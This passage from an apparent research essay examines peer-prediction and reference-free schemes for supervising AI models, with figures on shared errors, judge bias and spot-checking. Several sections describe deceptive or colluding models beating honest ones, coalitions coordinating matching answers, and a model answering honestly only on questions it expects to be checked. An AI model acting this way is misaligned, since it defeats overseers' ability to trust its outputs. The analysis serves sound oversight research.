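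A poor reference also works, but it takes many more questions. If the reference is right only 55% of the time, the two agreement rates are 54% and 52%. If the two models' errors are also independent of each other, the operator needs about 3,400 questions for this gap to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 210 with the better reference.

### How shared errors reverse the ranking

Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions, and the operator ranks each by its average agreement with the other four.

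| Model's accuracy | All errors independent | The three weakest make the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 62% |
| 80% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 60% (three models) | 54.5% | 78.5% |

When the three weakest models share their errors, they move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Scoring by mutual information exaggerates the effect. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the best model's mutual information with its peers averages 0.04 nats per peer, while each of the three weakest averages 0.35.

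Models that are otherwise unalike can also share errors because they find the same questions misleading. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are misleading. The reference and a weak model are each right on 95% of the easy questions and 30% of the misleading ones, while a strong model is right on 95% of the easy questions and 90% of the misleading ones. All three make their mistakes independently on any given question. The reference is right on 62.5% of all questions, well above chance, but the weak model agrees with it on 74% of them and the strong model on only 62%.

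The theorem excludes this case because it requires independence across the whole set of questions, meaning that questions hard for one model are no harder than average for another. A model that knows more than its checkers will often violate this condition, since its advantage is on the questions they get wrong.

Yuan and colleagues found that real models violate it too. They tested 16 models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, on competition mathematics problems. When they picked one model at random as the reference, the correlation between agreement with that model and accuracy averaged only 0.28. Models from the same family tended to score one another higher. Averaging each model's agreement with all the models raised the correlation to 0.87.

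Their full method raised it to 0.97. It gives more weight to references that agree more with the others, and repeatedly drops the one with the lowest weight. This works if the weak models agree least with the others. In the five-model example with shared errors, the method would drop the 80% model first and the 90% model next, leaving only references that make the same errors.

The mathematics problems also suited the method because their answers are numbers or expressions. Two models that both get such a problem wrong will often give different answers, so agreement is a good sign that both are right. Simple averaging still worked less well on harder subjects, with a correlation of 0.96 for pre-algebra and 0.74 for intermediate algebra. Yuan and colleagues advise against using questions that are obviously beyond the models' ability. This advice makes sense for ranking models, but it excludes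 the questions for which supervisors most need a method that doesn't require correct answers.

### How much models' errors overlap

PEG, the scheme that rewards a panel of labellers, assumes that separate models make independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how far models depart from this assumption, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. Using only these questions excludes cases where two models agree because both are right.

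| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if chosen at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

Even independent models can match on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two independent models each choose among three wrong options with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they match 46% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose uniformly at random. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. The cause matters little for peer prediction, because a match on a tempting wrong answer can earn the same reward either way.

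On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

More accurate models shared more errors. On Helm, the overlap for two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy was 13.5 percentage points higher than for two models of average accuracy. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5.0 points, coming from the same company added 6.6, and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6.

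Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the results with ratings they made themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Résumé fit has no objective answer, so the models may have shared a reasonable view that the human raters didn't hold. Still, two models can agree closely on a judgment that people would not make, which is a concern for tasks like peer review.

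Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They take how often two models agree, subtract how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree, and divide the result by the largest possible difference. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 75% of the time, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.28. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence by using the probabilities they give to each option.

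They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. Question difficulty explained little of this increase, because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

Shared errors also mislead LLM judges. Kim and colleagues had one model judge the others by using its own answers as the answer key. The judge then accepts any mistake it would have made and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. If the judge is right 70% of the time, a perfect model scores 70% and an exact copy of the judge scores 100%. In the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

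Goel and colleagues found the same bias when AI judges graded written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after adjusting for accuracy. So replacing peer prediction with a judge doesn't remove the problem of shared errors.

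Both studies used models available by mid-2025. They compare stronger and weaker models from roughly the same period, so they don't show whether errors have become more alike since then.

### Do models also write alike?

The evidence on open-ended answers is less settled. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made a similar claim about open-ended answers. In its main example, it reported that models' responses to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two groups.

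Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. They grouped the same kind of responses by several methods, including by what each response compared time to, and none of the methods produced two groups. They also object to the original paper's baseline, the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts, because any two answers to the same question have a lot in common, whoever writes them. Some extra similarity remained with a stricter baseline, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

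Peer prediction has the same problem with baselines. Plain GEM gives a review credit just for revealing what the paper is about. The synopsis in GEM-S works like a stricter baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompting reliably made responses more varied, so an operator could use it to get more varied answers from the same models. But more varied wording doesn't make mistakes more independent, and the study measured the diversity of responses, not their accuracy.

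### When several participants deceive

Models can share errors even when all of them are honest, but deceptive participants can cause the same problem. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, two deceptive copies out of four were enough to outscore the honest ones when Mistral 7B did the scoring, but not when SmolLM 360M did.

These copies had the same instructions but didn't plan their answers together, so this doesn't test deliberate collusion. The theorems don't cover collusion either, and Qiu and colleagues call it a challenging open problem. They hope for guarantees like those for *Byzantine fault tolerance*, which lets a computer network keep working even if some of its machines send false messages. Such guarantees normally hold only while the share of faulty machines stays below some limit.

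The share of deceptive participants also matters for training. If most participants in Qiu and colleagues' repair experiment had been deceptive and Mistral had done the scoring, many of the preference pairs would probably have trained the model toward deception. This could happen even if each deceptive participant would have scored higher by being honest, because the pairs compare different participants' answers.

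A coalition might not need a majority to outscore honest participants. Suppose the scoring model's probabilities are the same as in the circle puzzle, but the correct answer is 3 and three of ten participants agree in advance to say 4. Each of the three then scores −0.12, while each of the seven honest participants scores −0.22. With only two colluders, the honest participants score higher, at −0.05 against −0.66.

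Longer answers give a coalition more ways to coordinate. Its members could agree on an unusual argument, or even a whole paragraph, that the scoring model would not predict without seeing one of their answers. A few hundred matching words could then outweigh everything honest participants write about the question. An operator could look for copied text, but the same reasoning in different words would be harder to detect.

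### References and labels written by models

GEM compares a model's reviews with reviews written by people, which helps if the people's mistakes differ from the model's. Xu and colleagues warn that the comparison loses this benefit if the reference reviewers also use models. If every reference reviewer submitted reviews written by GPT-4o, GEM might give its highest score to GPT-4o, even if another model wrote better reviews.

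This can happen without any copying. Two separate runs of GPT-4o on the same paper tend to raise the same points, even though neither has access to the other's output. Scores based on such references then measure how well a reviewer predicts GPT-4o, which gives GPT-4o an obvious advantage. Reviews written before such models became common avoid the problem, but they may be in the training data of the models being tested.

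*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which people paid to label data have a language model do the work. An operator can reduce this problem by paying only for what two workers' labels have in common beyond the model's answer, which is treated as GEM-S treats a synopsis. In the following example, each correct label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". A worker who does the job is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

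| Pair of workers | Mutual information, in nats | Mutual information given the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both do the work | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| One works, one pastes the model's answer | 0.029 | 0 |
| Both paste the model's answer | 0.693 | 0 |

When pay is based on ordinary mutual information, two workers who paste the model's answers earn about 54 times as much as two who do the job. One who pastes while matched with an honest worker still earns more than twice as much as by working honestly, because the model is more accurate than the person it replaces. An operator who wants only accurate labels might not mind this, but one who wants independent human judgments gets nothing from a pasted answer.

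Once the operator takes the model's answer into account, only the pair who did the work earn anything. Their payment falls by more than half, because the model's answer already contained some of what they reported. The operator also has to guess which model the workers used. If two workers paste from a different model, they will still be paid for the errors that it doesn't share with the operator's model.

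Human labels can be useful even when they contain errors. In a reading comprehension test, Yuan and colleagues treated one fallible human annotator as an extra reference alongside the models. They report that this ranked the models more accurately than comparing them with the annotator alone, especially when there were few questions.

### Coordinating on a cheap signal

Participants can also coordinate without communicating or using the same model. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown consider students who grade essays. A student can read an essay carefully or simply grade it by its length. Everyone sees the same length, so grades based on it match perfectly.

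They prove that if a scheme uses only the participants' reports and has no prior information about how those reports should be related, it can't guarantee that honest, careful grading is rewarded at least as much as any other equilibrium for every participant. The proof relies on the operator's inability to tell which signal the reports reflect. Suppose a scheme can elicit reports of either quality or length, and rewards reports of quality at least as much. In another class, quality might follow the statistical pattern that length follows here, and length the pattern of quality. Reports of length in that class would look like reports of quality in this one, so the scheme would reward length at least as much as quality. If careful reading also takes effort, students in that class are strictly better off reporting length.

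A language model that scores written answers has some prior knowledge, so it might avoid this result. That knowledge would have to include which shared features are irrelevant, and the operator would have to remove those features from the score.

Experiments with people give mixed results. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite several in which participants reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative reports.

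### Spot checks against trusted answers

If the operator can obtain some trusted answers, it can use a simpler scheme. It checks a random share of each participant's reports against those answers, pays according to how well they match, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Participants have no reason to coordinate because their payments don't depend on their peers' reports.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that peer prediction can increase the number of checks needed when there is a low-effort signal to coordinate on, even though it provides an incentive on the unchecked reports too.

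Suppose half of all essays are good and half are long, with length unrelated to quality. A careful student judges 80% of essays correctly, and a teaching assistant judges 90% correctly. For each essay, a student earns 20 points for a match and loses 20 points times the match rate on different essays. Students earn the following average points, before subtracting effort.

| What all students do | Compared with the assistant | Compared with another student |
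|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and report honestly | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Grade by length | 0 | 10 |

Suppose careful reading takes effort that a student counts as a loss of one point. If the operator relies on spot checks alone, checking 21% of reports is enough to make careful reading the student's best choice whatever the others do, because 0.21 × 4.8 is just over 1. If the operator uses peer prediction for the unchecked reports, it must check at least 66% of all reports before honest grading leaves the student better off than grading by length, because the checks must also outweigh the reward for coordinating.

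The general theorem requires that, without any checks and before subtracting anything for effort, coordinating on the low-effort signal is an equilibrium that earns more than honesty. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that every scheme they know of that works without a known prior meets this condition when the low-effort signal is evenly distributed, although for some schemes they also assume a symmetric scoring rule. Peer prediction would look much better if students had no low-effort signal in common. In the example, even without checks, lazy students would then earn nothing, while honest ones would earn 3.6 points for one point of effort.

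Wright and others successfully used spot checks for peer grading in a large class over three years. But the theorem assumes that participants use the same strategy on every item. A capable model might recognize which questions its supervisors can check, answer those honestly, and use another strategy on the rest. Random checks don't prevent this if the operator can only check questions that people can answer.

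A scheme by de Alfaro and others (2015) tries to keep many students honest using only a few trusted grades. It arranges the students in a tree, checks only the top layer against trusted grades, and compares each lower layer with the one above. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, so does each layer below it, which makes honesty the only equilibrium. For AI supervision, people would still need to be able to check the top layer's questions, and errors that the layers share would pass down the tree along with the honest answers.

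### Would more varied models help?

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the reduction can be small, particularly among accurate models. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, then n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Under this formula, the earlier estimate that ten model judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones implies that ρ is about 0.21. At that correlation, a group of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones, however large it was.

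Differences between models' errors are useful when an operator can find them. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where its initial errors differed more from the weaker model's, even after adjusting for the gap in accuracy. Some of the gain came on questions that the stronger model got wrong even when trained on correct labels, so the weaker model contributed knowledge of its own.

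An operator might therefore choose participants by how much their errors differ rather than by which company built them. But the measures from Kim and colleagues and from Goel and colleagues both require correct answers, so the operator can compare errors only on questions with known answers. Participants whose errors differ on those questions may still share errors on harder ones.

A better voting rule can help only if some participants know the answer. Prelec's rule, often called *surprisingly popular* voting, chooses the answer that is more popular than people predict, so it can overrule a mistaken majority. If three of ten models say that the circle rotates 4 times, and the models predict on average that only 20% will say so, the rule chooses 4. If all ten say 3, the rule can only choose 3. If three models share an unusual mistake that the others don't expect, the rule chooses the mistake.
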